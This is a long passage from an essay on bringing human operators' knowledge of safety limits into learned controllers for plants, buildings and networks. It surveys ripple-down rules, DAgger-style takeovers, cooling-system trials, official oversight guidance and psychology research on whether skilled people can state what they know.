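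Engineers can partly get around this by combining physics with data. Colen and colleagues had a program learn a formula for the energy while it learned to control the machine. With eight cavities, it found a simple sum that an engineer could check, with nearly the right coefficients. The full problem had 197 cavities and three objectives. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty never reached the target energy on two of the objectives and succeeded in half of its trials on the third. A version that used a neural network to predict the energy succeeded every time. The version with a readable formula failed in one of eight trials on two of the objectives. All three methods treated the energy target as a soft constraint. Colen and colleagues also warn that methods with built-in physics can fail when hardware and noise obscure the physical rules, or even which variables matter.

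The usual response is to add a safety margin. Nekoei and colleagues suggest conservative limits or worst-case assumptions where a digital twin is imperfect. In the simplified battery example, the generator can stop once the battery is a little over 14 per cent charged. If engineers assume that an old generator might take six minutes to warm up instead of three, the battery has to cover 11 minutes and needs a charge of about 18 per cent, so the generator must burn fuel for longer. One such margin adds little fuel use, but adding margins for hundreds of uncertain values could remove much of the benefit of a learned controller.

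Worst-case assumptions also depend on someone knowing how bad conditions can get. The microgrid's shield uses the fastest changes in the historical record, so a storm that cuts the wind faster than any on record could still cause a shortage. An operator who remembers such a storm from 20 years ago can tell engineers that their worst case is too mild.

A margin can allow for an error in a number, but it can't make up for a variable that the constraint leaves out. The waterworks could double its margin on the water level and still destroy a pump through vibration, because the constraint doesn't include the pump's speed. Operators can point out the missing variable, and they can also help engineers limit extra margin to where it is needed. If they report that only one generator starts slowly in cold weather, engineers can time a few winter starts and extend the look-ahead for that machine alone.

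## Letting operators correct the controller in use

A manager can easily tell whether a cooling plant's current state breaks a limit, but finds it very hard to list every limit in advance. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues met this difficulty when they asked building managers for a complete set of constraints (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Researchers in interactive machine learning would therefore collect much of this knowledge while the controller runs. Operators step in when the controller does something they object to, and each objection concerns a real case with the readings still on the screen.

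### Ripple-down rules

The method began with an expert system, GARVAN-ES1, which interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney and proved hard to maintain. In the late 1980s the Australian computer scientists Paul Compton and Bob Jansen argued that experts justify a conclusion rather than explain how they reached it, and that the justification depends on the context. A doctor ruling out one disease will cite different evidence from a doctor ruling out another. Compton and Jansen therefore stopped asking for general rules and asked experts to justify one correction at a time.

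In their method, ripple-down rules, the program stores each rule with the case that prompted it. When the program reaches a wrong conclusion, the expert supplies the right one. The program then shows the new case beside the stored case, and the expert picks a feature that separates them. That feature becomes the condition of an exception, which the program attaches to the old rule without changing the rule itself.

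Here is how two corrections might go at the waterworks from the earlier examples:

| | Condition | Action | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | Flow is below target | Speed up the pump | June: 16 °C, well steady, tank 60% full |
| First exception | The well is falling but the river is steady | Slow the pump | January: 0 °C, well falling, tank 95% full |
| Exception to the first exception | The tank is less than 20% full | Open the second intake, then slow the pump | February: 0 °C, well falling, tank 15% full |

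In January ice blocks the screen, the flow drops, and the program proposes to speed up the pump, but the operator objects. The January case differs from the June case in temperature, well level and tank level, and she picks the falling well level as the condition for an exception. In February this exception applies, but the town's tank is nearly empty and she wants the second intake opened first. This case differs from January's only in tank level, so she makes that the condition for a second exception.

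The program uses the deepest exception whose condition holds. The June case still gets its original answer because the well was steady. The 20 per cent threshold is much less certain, since the two winter cases show only that it lies between 15 and 95 per cent. The comparison also protects only the stored cases. If the original rule was right on a day that nobody stored, a new exception could make the program wrong on similar days, and the operator would have to correct it again.

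### Thousands of rules, a minute or two each

The first large test was PEIRS, a program that wrote comments on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that a junior pathology doctor built about 2,000 rules, all but about 200 of them after the program went into routine use. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when it installed an information system that could not exchange cases with the program.

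Several people behind PEIRS founded Pacific Knowledge Systems to sell the method. Its customers' pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days' training, and the median time to add one is a minute or two. The largest set has about 16,000 rules. Another grew to 3,000 over eight years. Adding those rules took 28 hours in the first year and about ten or fewer in each later year, for a total of about 98 hours at most, or two minutes a rule. XCON's builders averaged about one rule per person-week, but that figure includes programming and testing, so the comparison overstates the advantage of ripple-down rules. Many of the figures also come from the company, in which Compton holds a small stake. Still, the speed is plausible, since a pathologist who wants to change a comment has already noticed the feature that makes it wrong.

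Rules that people justify may also carry over better to new conditions. IBM researchers compared ripple-down rules with a commercial tool and two statistical learning methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four did about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, but the rules did much better than the others on addresses from the whole country.

A pathology laboratory is close to ideal for this method because it produces many cases a day and a pathologist can catch a bad comment before it reaches a doctor. The waterworks, by contrast, might see ice on three nights in ten years, and a wrong command reaches the pump at once. Even in pathology, people make fewer corrections as they come to trust the system. Across the company's customers, over 80 per cent of patient-specific reports now go out without a human check, so an error in one of those reports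 leads to a new rule only if somebody notices it later.

### Takeovers as training data

Operators can correct a learned controller by taking over from it. Behavioural cloning fails when small errors carry the controller into states that the operator's traces don't cover. DAgger, an algorithm that Stéphane Ross and colleagues published in 2011, collects examples from those states. The controller runs, an expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches, and the engineers add these examples to the training data and retrain the controller. Repeating this teaches the controller to recover from its mistakes.

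A half-trained controller can do damage while it collects these mistakes, so later versions decide at each moment whether the expert or the controller should be in charge. SafeDAgger trains a second program to predict when the controller's action would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. LazyDAgger uses a high threshold for calling the expert and a low one for handing back control, which stops control from switching back and forth.

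Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, replaced the second program with a region that they calculate in advance from the expert's own runs. For each moment after the start of a run, the region contains the states in which the expert would probably be. Joined together over time, these regions form a tube. The expert takes over when:

$$\lVert A_t(s_t-c_t)\rVert>\beta_+\,r_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $c_t$ is the centre of the tube, $r_t$ is its radius, and $A_t$ rescales the variables so the program can combine them into one distance. The expert hands back control when the distance falls below $\beta_-r_t$. In a simple navigation task, Lemmel and colleagues set $\beta_+$ to 0.7 and $\beta_-$ to 0.2. Suppose the water level in a well is normally 3.0 metres ten minutes after a pump starts, and the tube's radius is 0.5 metres. With the same settings, the operator would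 take over once the level was 0.35 metres from normal and hand back control once it was within 0.10 metres.

They also tested the method on two simulated pendulums and two simulated walking robots. It needed significantly fewer handovers than earlier methods before the controllers could operate without help, and the controllers still performed well. Its results were also less sensitive to the choice of thresholds than LazyDAgger's.

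The "expert" in these tests was another trained program, which responds instantly and without the lapses in attention a human operator can have. Lemmel and colleagues calculated their tubes at a confidence level of only 80 per cent, which would be low for a plant. The method also requires tracking how far into a run the machine is, so it suits a reactor start-up or a batch process better than a waterworks that has been running for months.

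### Vetoes as constraints

Retraining makes the mistake less likely to recur but doesn't rule it out. One night's correction may have little influence among thousands of ordinary examples, just as rare precautions can disappear from a pruned decision tree. A constraint in a shield takes effect immediately and doesn't depend on what the controller has learned.

A veto by itself is too narrow to serve as a constraint, because it covers only one action in one state. An engineer can widen it with the ripple-down question, by showing the operator the vetoed case beside the most similar case she allowed and asking what makes the difference. Her answer identifies the variable, and the threshold lies between that variable's values in the two cases, as it did with the tank levels in the example.

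Ordinary control traces rarely bracket an operator's limit in this way, because operators stay within their own safety margin. Suppose a learned controller heats a tank to 82 °C while the operator watches without concern, and she steps in at 85 °C. Her limit is then between 82 and 85 °C, but this is only where she becomes uncomfortable, and the tank itself might be safe at 95 °C.

Some vetoes will be wrong. At ENEOS Materials, for example, operators worried about valve movements that were harmless, and vetoing them would have been a mistake. A veto should therefore stop the action at once, but it should become a lasting constraint only after someone has recorded and checked the reason. The lack of a veto is only weak evidence that an action was acceptable, since the operator may have been looking at a different screen.

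### Cooling data centres and buildings

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a program that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators checked and applied its recommendations by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators learned practices from the program, such as spreading the load across more equipment, but found applying the recommendations took too much effort. The next version controlled the cooling directly. It chooses settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day, so a person who spent one minute checking each choice would need almost five hours a day.

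The operators supplied the safety constraints for this version. A control system on site rechecked each command against its own limits, and operators could leave AI control whenever they wanted. The engineers also kept the program within a narrow operating range at first, which they knew would reduce the savings. Over nine months, the efficiency gain grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent. The company measured the gain against historical performance, without a side-by-side trial, so changes in equipment or weather could account for part of it.

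Luo and colleagues then adapted the approach to commercial buildings, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm they describe as similar to the one in the data centres. They ran it at a university's cooling plant and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. With the facility managers and Trane, which supplied the building controls, they drew up 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings. The managers had never had to think about constraints in this form.

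The program could guarantee the limits on actions, but had to predict whether an action would break a limit on readings. It used ten neural networks and accepted an action only if:

$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the networks' predictions, $\sigma$ is their spread, and $u$ is the limit. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. With a limit of 45 °F, an average prediction of 44.6 °F passes if the spread is 0.3 but fails if it is 0.5. Small breaches were tolerable, but a soft constraint was impractical because the team found it very hard to get anyone to say what penalty a breach should carry.

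Running the controller exposed mistakes in the list of constraints. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action, so the controller had to return the plant to the older rule-based program. The engineers identified the conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to fix them. They also compared the two programs' decisions and found several occasions when the older program took an action that the learned controller would also have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. Some limits were so tight that even the older program broke them.

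These mistakes all made the list too strict. Such mistakes are easier to notice than missing constraints, because the controller runs out of options or can't do things its predecessor did, and a missing constraint causes neither problem. Three months at each site would probably expose a comfort problem, but may be too short to show that a new operating pattern wears out a pump.

Another episode shows that a constraint depends on the accuracy of the sensor used to check it. The shared supply pipe had a limit of 45 °F, and one chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the pipe's sensor, so the controller learned to set that chiller to 47 °F, which gave a reading of 45 °F in the pipe. This was acceptable because the limit applied to the pipe. If the pipe's sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have satisfied the constraint while the water was too warm.

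Luo and colleagues measured their savings of 9 and 13 per cent by alternating the two programs daily and comparing hours with similar weather and demand. They had tuned the older program beforehand, so an average building might save more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classes the trials as field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Learned control has since run for longer elsewhere, including more than four years on the ENEOS column.

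In both buildings, corrections to the constraints went through discussions among engineers, Trane and the managers. Luo and colleagues left a more direct way for people to teach the controller as future work.

### Joint decisions on grids, railways and air traffic

AI4REALNET, a research project with European Union and Swiss funding, would make correction part of everyday operation. *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes its plans for programs that learn together with operators and autonomous programs that operators supervise. The project uses open simulators of power grids, railways and air traffic. A later article by Mussi and colleagues developed the argument with organisations that run such networks, including the grid companies RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways, and Portugal's air traffic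 service.

These networks offer far more actions than a person can try in the minutes available, so it makes sense to let a program search through them. But operators know priorities and circumstances that nobody has entered into the program, so they need to check its proposals. If the exchange works, the program learns from their objections and the operators learn where it is unreliable. Mussi and colleagues add that operators need meaningful tasks, some autonomy and timely feedback, or they will have little motivation to work with the program.

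Railway companies are considering two arrangements. In one, the program reschedules delayed trains itself, and supervisors adjust settings such as which trains take priority. In the other, dispatchers and the program both suggest changes and check each other's. The second should produce better corrections, because a dispatcher judges a particular plan, while a supervisor who changes a priority setting is again stating a general rule.

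Air traffic control supervisors currently have no integrated tool to help them decide when to split a busy sector of airspace or merge quiet ones. A program could predict when a change is needed, then either recommend a new division or implement it. Such uses are still mostly proposals, and Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that few real systems learn with their operators in this way.

### Official guidance on human oversight

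In December 2025, security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint advice on using AI in systems that control physical equipment. The agencies, led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They say every process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. Where a program changes control logic itself, they advise designers to add points at which a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change of state brings in a person.

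The agencies also recommend training staff to check a program's output against other evidence, including vibration readings and their own senses. That would preserve some of the informal signals that Rasmussen's operators relied on. The document is only guidance, and each owner decides how much unsupervised control to allow.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is planning more specific guidance, which Sheh and Stanley (2026) outline in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*. The April outline gives examples such as optimisation programs that degrade gradually in bad conditions and alert human supervisors, but it doesn't yet recommend particular practices.

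In May 2026 ASD's ACSC (2026) and its partners advised organisations to introduce AI agents (programs that plan and act with little supervision) in stages and only for low-risk tasks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the same guidance calls for human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as for system resets and deleted records. These are not plant operations, so a plant engineer would have to decide which valve movements need approval.

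### Skill that fades without practice

All of this assumes that operators will still know when to object. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) questions that assumption. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Manual skill declines without practice, and knowledge becomes harder to recall when it goes unused for a long time. An operator who has only monitored a plant for years may therefore have a beginner's skill when they have to take over. They are also likely to take over in abnormal conditions, which demand more skill than everyday control did.

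Bainbridge noted that early automated plants depended on the skill of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have this experience. The best corrections to a learned controller may therefore come in its first few years, while the former manual operators are still at work. The 2025 guidance also lists the loss of manual skill as a risk. Bainbridge also pointed out that people can't watch effectively for long when almost nothing happens. If engineers install a program because its decisions are better or faster than a person's, the person may be unable to judge whether a particular decision is right.

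The usual remedies are simulator training and regular periods of manual control. The manual periods may not add much to running costs. The ENEOS controller uses about 40 per cent less steam than manual operation did, so manual operation uses about 67 per cent more. Running the column by hand for one day in thirty would therefore raise total steam use by about 2 per cent. Operators can also learn from the automation, as those at Google and ENEOS did, but learning better settings doesn't give them practice at recoveries.

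### Harm that no veto can prevent

Some processes move too fast for an operator to veto the controller's actions in time. In the earlier example, a partly blocked screen made the water level in the well fall by 0.15 metres a minute, and the pump took two minutes to slow down. An operator who takes another three minutes to notice and decide needs 0.75 metres to spare at the start, compared with 0.3 metres for a shield that reacts immediately. On a power grid, a fault can spread in seconds, so a person can only set the limits beforehand. Requiring approval before each action would solve the timing problem on slower plants, but it would bring back the workload that Google's operators complained about.

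Actions that cause damage very slowly are just as hard to veto. If a pump vibrates slightly for six weeks, the operator may never see a particular moment to object.

The remaining objection is that corrections cover only what has already gone wrong. PEIRS acquired about 1,800 of its rules in use, which is tolerable when a pathologist catches the mistakes but much less so when each mistake could wreck a pump. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes a partial answer, an attempt by developers of ripple-down rules to build a program that would detect cases beyond its competence and ask for help. At a plant, such a warning could come before any damage, but only if the instruments record whatever makes the case unusual.

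Operators can also make many of their corrections before the controller runs the plant, by watching it in a simulator and vetoing actions they think are wrong. Mistakes there can't damage the plant, and the engineers can simulate as many icy nights as they want. But if the simulator leaves out vibration, an operator who watches the pump settle at 1,200 revolutions a minute won't hear the noise that would lead them to veto that speed in the plant.

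## Whether skilled operators can say what they do

When an operator vetoes a learned controller's action, an engineer can ask her how this case differs from the last one she allowed, but her answer helps only if she knows. Interviewers also rely on operators to explain what they do, and the researchers who infer limits from control traces doubt that operators can. Much of the evidence for this doubt comes from psychology experiments in which people learned to control something and then struggled to explain how.

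Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about introspection rest partly on an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when asked. An operator who slowed a pump out of habit might likewise overlook the habit and give the textbook reason. But the shoppers had no skill to explain, and they answered the kind of "why" question that Ericsson and Simon consider unreliable, so a control task is a fairer test of whether skilled operators can say what they do.

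### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, used simple computer simulations, one of them an imaginary sugar factory. At each step, the player chooses a workforce of between 100 and 1,200 and then sees how much sugar the factory has made. The player doesn't know the rule:

$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1} + N_t$$

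Here $P_t$ is the output in thousands of tons, $W_t$ is the workforce in hundreds, and $N_t$ is chosen at random from −1, 0 and 1. The program keeps the output between 1,000 and 12,000 tons. The target is 9,000 tons, and 8,000 or 10,000 also counts as on target.

Because the rule subtracts the last output, the same workforce can have very different results. Suppose two players start at 6,000 tons and there is no random variation. One always employs 900 workers. The other chooses a number about halfway between the last output and the target:

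| Step | Always 900 workers: output | Halfway rule: workers | Halfway rule: output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 800 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 900 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

The first player never hits the target and the second hits it every time, although both employ 900 workers in steps 2 and 3.

Practice made people better at controlling these systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Instruction in how the systems worked improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to think aloud as they worked. The two kinds of knowledge were therefore not completely separate. Thinking aloud without instruction had no effect on either control or answers.

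*Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997) reviews research on knowledge that people find hard to express. It reports that when the experimenters asked people how they had reached the target, many protested that they couldn't put it into words. Others wrote only that they had raised and lowered the workforce to change the sugar level.

Stanley, Mathews and colleagues ran a more practical test in 1989. After every ten trials, people wrote complete instructions for someone else, and newcomers then tried to control the system by following them. The instructions helped newcomers only if they were written about four blocks, or some 40 trials, after the writer's own performance had suddenly improved. In the same year, McGeorge and Burton turned people's stated methods into computer programs, and only about a third of the programs performed as well as the people who had described the methods.

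These two studies are stronger evidence than the questionnaire because they measured whether someone else could use people's descriptions of what they did. They also show that some people who could not describe this at first could do so later.

### Why good players might know fewer answers

In Berry and Broadbent's data, people who controlled the system better tended to answer fewer questions about it correctly. Some psychologists concluded that people have two ways of learning, one that produces knowledge they can report and one that doesn't, and that each can interfere with the other.

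Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offered a simpler explanation. The factory has 12 levels of output and 12 possible workforces, which makes 144 combinations, and each question was about what would follow one of them. A good player soon reaches 9,000 tons and stays nearby, so they keep meeting the same few combinations. A poor player meets more of them, and may know more of the answers for that reason alone.

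To test this, 38 students at the University of Bonn played two blocks of 30 trials and then answered 12 questions. On average they met about 20 different combinations in each block and got 5 of the 12 answers right. The correlations below run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation:

| Students | Hits and combinations met | Correct answers and combinations met | Hits and correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
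| All 38, first block | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| All 38, second block | −0.40 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| Subgroup of 28, second block | −0.67 | 0.64 | −0.73 |
| Remaining 10, second block | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

If the explanation is right, players with more hits should have met fewer combinations, and players who met more combinations should know more answers. Both were true in the second block. The students also answered 56 per cent of questions correctly for combinations they had met, compared with 39 per cent for those they hadn't.

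The support is moderate. With a correlation of 0.37, the number of combinations accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in the answers. The correlation of −0.10 between hits and answers is too small to distinguish from zero, so the experiment didn't clearly reproduce the finding it was meant to explain. Buchner and colleagues reply that the original correlations varied widely, from 0.21 to −0.80, with an average of −0.31.

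They had expected the pattern only among people who were partway through learning, because people who have learned nothing do badly at both control and questions, and people who have worked out the rule do well at both. A statistical program separated 10 students of these two kinds from the other 28, and the pattern was much stronger among the 28. Some of that strength comes from the sorting, because the program grouped students by their hits and answers. It didn't use the number of combinations they had encountered, so the correlations with that number are better evidence.

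In a second experiment, with 81 students, Buchner and colleagues gave some players a new target in each of three blocks, expecting them to see more of the factory and answer more questions correctly. These players met more combinations than players with a fixed target (39.5 on average, against 31.1) but answered fewer of the 24 questions correctly (8.2 against 9.7), probably because they had met too many combinations to remember. Questions about the largest and smallest workforces made up 40 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 29 per cent for the other group, so moving around the range seems to have taught them a simple rule about its ends. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask operators about limits, although nothing bad happened at the ends of the range in this experiment.

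Players can also do fairly well without understanding the factory. Five of the 38 students in the first experiment said the way to make 9,000 tons was to employ about 900 workers. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 players who did that on every trial. Random variation sometimes shrank the swings in output until they fell within the target range, and these players averaged 10.3 hits in 30 trials. The real students averaged 7.6 in the first block and 9.1 in the second. A player who used this method could describe it fully and still fail the questionnaire, so failing it is poor evidence that someone has a skill they can't describe.

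### Asking what to do next

The original questionnaire asked people to predict an output, but a player needs to know what to do. In 1989 Marescaux, Luc and Karnas asked people which workforce they would choose next, and took some of the situations from each person's own game. People did better on those situations than on invented ones. When they had chosen correctly in a situation during the game, they repeated that choice 57 per cent of the time.

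In *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, Dienes and Fahey describe a similar experiment with 20 volunteers who had played 80 trials. The volunteers chose a suitable workforce for 26 per cent of the output levels they had met before and 7 per cent of new levels. Dienes and Fahey argue that players build up a table of what worked in each situation rather than learn a general rule. Recognising a situation made no detectable difference to whether a volunteer handled it correctly, so people could use an entry in the table without remembering where it came from.

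This supports asking operators about particular incidents rather than general principles. It is also another reason to doubt answers to what-if questions in a critical decision interview. An engineer should ask the operator whether she has ever faced the situation she is describing, and should also check the control traces, since she may not remember.

Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, reviewed the sugar-factory research and found little evidence for a strong split between skill and the knowledge people can report. Dienes and Berry likewise conclude that people can report what they know when the questions closely match the task. They think, however, that people may give correct answers while believing that they are guessing. Experiments in which people learned to recognise strings of letters that followed hidden rules provide good evidence of this,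 but at the time of the review nobody had tested it on control tasks by asking people how confident they were. If the same is true of operators, an interviewer who discards every answer described as a guess will lose some real limits.

Delays seem to make a system especially hard to describe. In 1988 Berry and Broadbent compared two versions of a task in which people tried to make a simulated person friendlier. Players could answer questions about the version in which the response depended on what they had just done, but not about the version in which it depended on what they had done one step earlier. Telling players to look for the underlying rule helped them with the first version but hurt them with the second. Process plants have many delays, and the difficulty of describing them may be one reason why short verbal rules like those in fuzzy control tend to leave out timing.

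In a later experiment by Berry, people who had watched someone else run the sugar factory were no better at running it themselves, though watching did help with the version of the friendliness task that had no delay. This suggests that operators who supervise a learned controller may not learn to run the process by watching it.

### Two students and a pole

Ivan Bratko, who co-wrote the crane study described earlier, tested whether people could turn a skill into a program. In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko describes how eight students learned to balance a pole on a simulated moving cart. They didn't know what they were controlling and saw only four bars, labelled A to D, which showed the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. The students could push the cart left or right with a fixed force. They had to bring the cart from one side of the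 track to the middle and keep it there for two seconds without dropping the pole. The simulator ran at an eighth of normal speed, and each student had 150 attempts.

Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write their method as a program that chose the force from the four values. Over about a week they wrote many versions, typically about 30 lines long, and none worked. The last one brought the cart to the middle, but then the pole fell as the program applied force to slow the cart.

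Yet control theory gives a solution that fits on one line:

$$F = 0.109\,x + 2.17\,\dot x + 26.53\,\theta + 6.78\,\dot\theta$$

Here $x$ is the cart's position in metres to the right of the middle, $\theta$ is the angle of the pole to the right of vertical, and the dots mark their rates of change. The program pushes right if $F$ is positive and left if it is negative. Suppose the cart is one metre left of the middle, with the pole upright and nothing moving. Then $F=-0.109$, so the program pushes the cart left, away from its goal. This tips the pole to the right, and the program can then push the cart right to catch it. If the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right, $F$ becomes $-0.109+1.327=1.218$. Someone describing the task by common sense would probably say to start by pushing the cart towards the middle.

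The students thought they had failed partly because some of their decisions were reflexes they weren't aware of. They also pointed out that the program could use only current values, whereas they had paid attention to how long a value had been moving in the same direction. They could describe that information, but the program they had been asked to write couldn't use it, so this second problem had nothing to do with tacit knowledge. An operator whose warning sign is "it's been creeping up since midnight" could have the same problem if the engineer's form for constraints accepts only present readings.

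One of the two students, Andrej Zalar, later used a machine-learning program on records of his own attempts, and it produced several controllers that worked. The comparison with the handwritten programs is not quite fair, because by then he knew that he was balancing a pole, could see it on the screen, and performed the two runs with special care to make them good examples. Nobody reports that he tried again to write a program by hand with that advantage. A program can also succeed at a task without recovering the skill of the person whose records it learned from. The learned controller reversed the force about five times as often as Zalar did, and its movements looked more like those of the textbook formula.

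Bratko got closer to the student's method by replacing the numbers with their signs and adding the direction of the previous push. A second learning program then found a short rule: keep pushing left while the pole is rotating left, and go on pushing left as it swings back, until it is nearly upright. The same rule applies in reverse on the right. It doesn't specify exactly when to reverse the push, and Bratko suggests that the student steered the cart by adjusting that moment. The skill could be described briefly, but it took a program to find the description. An engineer could use the same approach with operators, by drafting a rule from their traces and asking them whether it matches what they do.

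Evidence from two novices who had each succeeded at least once in 150 attempts gives very little basis for conclusions about experts. The study is a useful warning that someone can do a task and still fail to program it after a week of trying, but it can't show how common such failures are.

### What surgeons leave out

Studies of surgeons come closer to professional operators. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed the experts using cognitive task analysis, interviewed three more surgeons, and compiled a master list of 46 steps. Comparing the transcripts of the teaching sessions with that list gave these averages:

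| Type of step | Steps on the master list | Share the experts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 27 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 73% |
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |

The experts explained how to perform only 13 per cent of the action steps. They mentioned 44 per cent of all the steps when they first described the operation without help. Prompting raised this to 66 per cent.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found a similar gap with a procedure for inserting a shunt in the main artery of the thigh. Four surgeons described it from memory, five described it with instruments and visual aids, and one described it in a cognitive task analysis interview. The surgeons who were not interviewed left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions. The interview produced a more complete and accurate description,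 but because only one surgeon was interviewed, the difference could partly be due to that surgeon's skill at explaining.

Yates, Feldon and Clark describe a training course in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, and generalise from such findings that experts omit about 70 per cent of their decisions when they describe a complex task. These two studies are too narrow to support such a general claim. The 73 per cent in the airway study comes from three experts, who left out an average of 3.6 of five decisions.

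Experts may also omit steps they are able to describe. The surgeons in the airway study mentioned about 11 more steps once interviewers prompted them, so they already knew those steps. A teacher may skip a step because it seems obvious, or show it by hand without naming it, and both would appear as omissions in a transcript. These results fit Hoffman and Lintern's view that experts mainly need better support, but even prompted experts missed a third of the list.

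Asking several experts should help. If each one leaves out a share $q$ of the steps, and their omissions are unrelated, the share that all $n$ of them leave out is:

$$m = q^{\,n}$$

In the airway study, $q$ was 0.56 without prompting, so three experts together would miss about 18 per cent. With prompting, $q$ was 0.34 and three experts would miss about 4 per cent. Six experts without prompting would miss about 3 per cent, so in this calculation prompting helps about as much as doubling the number of experts.

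The real gaps are probably larger, because experts with the same training and habits are likely to leave out the same things. The surgical studies can't measure how much larger. The researchers compiled the airway list from surgeons' accounts, so it omits any step they all forgot. A plant has a further problem if the missing limit applies to one old pump, because only one or two operators may have ever worked with it.

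### Sixty trials and thirty years

Students in the sugar factory task had an hour or so of practice, while an operator may have had decades. More practice could make reports better or worse. In Stanley's study, people became able to give useful instructions some time after they had acquired the skill. People with amnesia ran the sugar factory as well as anyone in their first session but fell behind in the second, and Squire and Frambach suggested that the others had by then begun to build knowledge they could state. Buchner and colleagues, citing Sanderson's *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance* (1989), add that someone with long experience might eventually work out something like the factory's equation. But practice also removes the intermediate steps of a task from short-term memory, and the surgeons, who had far more practice than any student, left out most of their decisions.

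Both effects could be real if people explain a skill best some time after they learn it but before it becomes automatic. In that case, a plant might get better explanations from someone with five years' experience than from someone with 30, though nobody seems to have tested this on operators.

However, total years of service may be the wrong measure of practice with a rare hazard. An operator who has seen ice on the intake screen three times in ten years has had less practice with it than a student gets in the first few minutes of the sugar factory task. Her response to ice is therefore unlikely to have become automatic, and she should be able to recall her reasoning if she remembers the event. Operators are more likely to omit limits they deal with every day, such as a speed they always pass through quickly, but those limits also leave the most evidence in control traces.

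Operators have other advantages over students. They train newcomers, hand over to the next shift and write incident reports, so they have already had to put some of their knowledge into words. They also know what the equipment is and can picture how it behaves, for example when a pump empties a well. By contrast, the sugar factory's rule makes little sense for a factory, because a good result in one period reduces the next one, and Bratko's students were controlling four unexplained bars. Despite these advantages, Bainbridge's steelworks operators rarely explained their strategy.

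### Stating a limit without explaining the skill

All these experiments asked people to describe how to do something, but a constraint needs only a limit. Suppose the sugar factory's warehouse bursts if output goes above 11,000 tons. A student who has burst it once can say so without any idea of the equation. Anyone who knows the equation can then calculate which workforces are safe, allowing for the worst random variation:

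$$2W_t - P_{t-1} + 1 \le 11 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W_t \le \frac{10+P_{t-1}}{2}$$

The factory can safely employ up to 700 workers after an output of 5,000 tons, and up to 1,000 after 11,000 tons. The student would probably find this limit as hard to state as any other fact about the rule. If an interviewer pressed for a single number, the only answer that is safe after every possible output would be 500 workers, which is too few to hold output at 9,000 tons. It is better for the operator to say which states are bad, and for the engineer to use a model to work out which actions lead to them.

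The same applies to the pole. Neither student could write a program to balance it, but either could presumably have reported how far the third bar could move before the attempt ended. (The engineer would still have to calculate the states from which the pole is certain to fall.)

Operators may not be able to state all of the plant's limits. To report that a state is bad, an operator must have experienced it, heard about it or worked it out. According to Buchner's explanation, the best operators keep the plant close to its normal state, so they see it near its limits least often. The operators who know most about the limits may be those who worked through commissioning, start-ups and breakdowns, or who made more mistakes.

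### An experiment on limits

None of the studies above tested whether professional operators can state limits that they demonstrably respect. Researchers could test this by extending the trial of elicitation methods suggested earlier, which uses a simulated plant with known dangers. They would hide perhaps a dozen hazards in the plant. Some would depend on one displayed value, and others on a combination of values, a delay, or a sound that the plant's log doesn't record. Professional operators would run the plant for several weeks and discover the hazards from their consequences.

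The researchers would then need to establish what each operator had learned, independently of what the operator said. They could make a hazardous state the otherwise most attractive option and see whether the operator still avoided it. Ordinary control traces seldom include such a test. Next, they would ask the operator to state the limits in several ways, first with an open question and then in a critical decision interview. Finally, they would show the operator pairs of situations, ask which was more dangerous, and record how confident the operator was. Newcomers who had never run the plant should answer the same questions, to show how many of the limits a person could guess.

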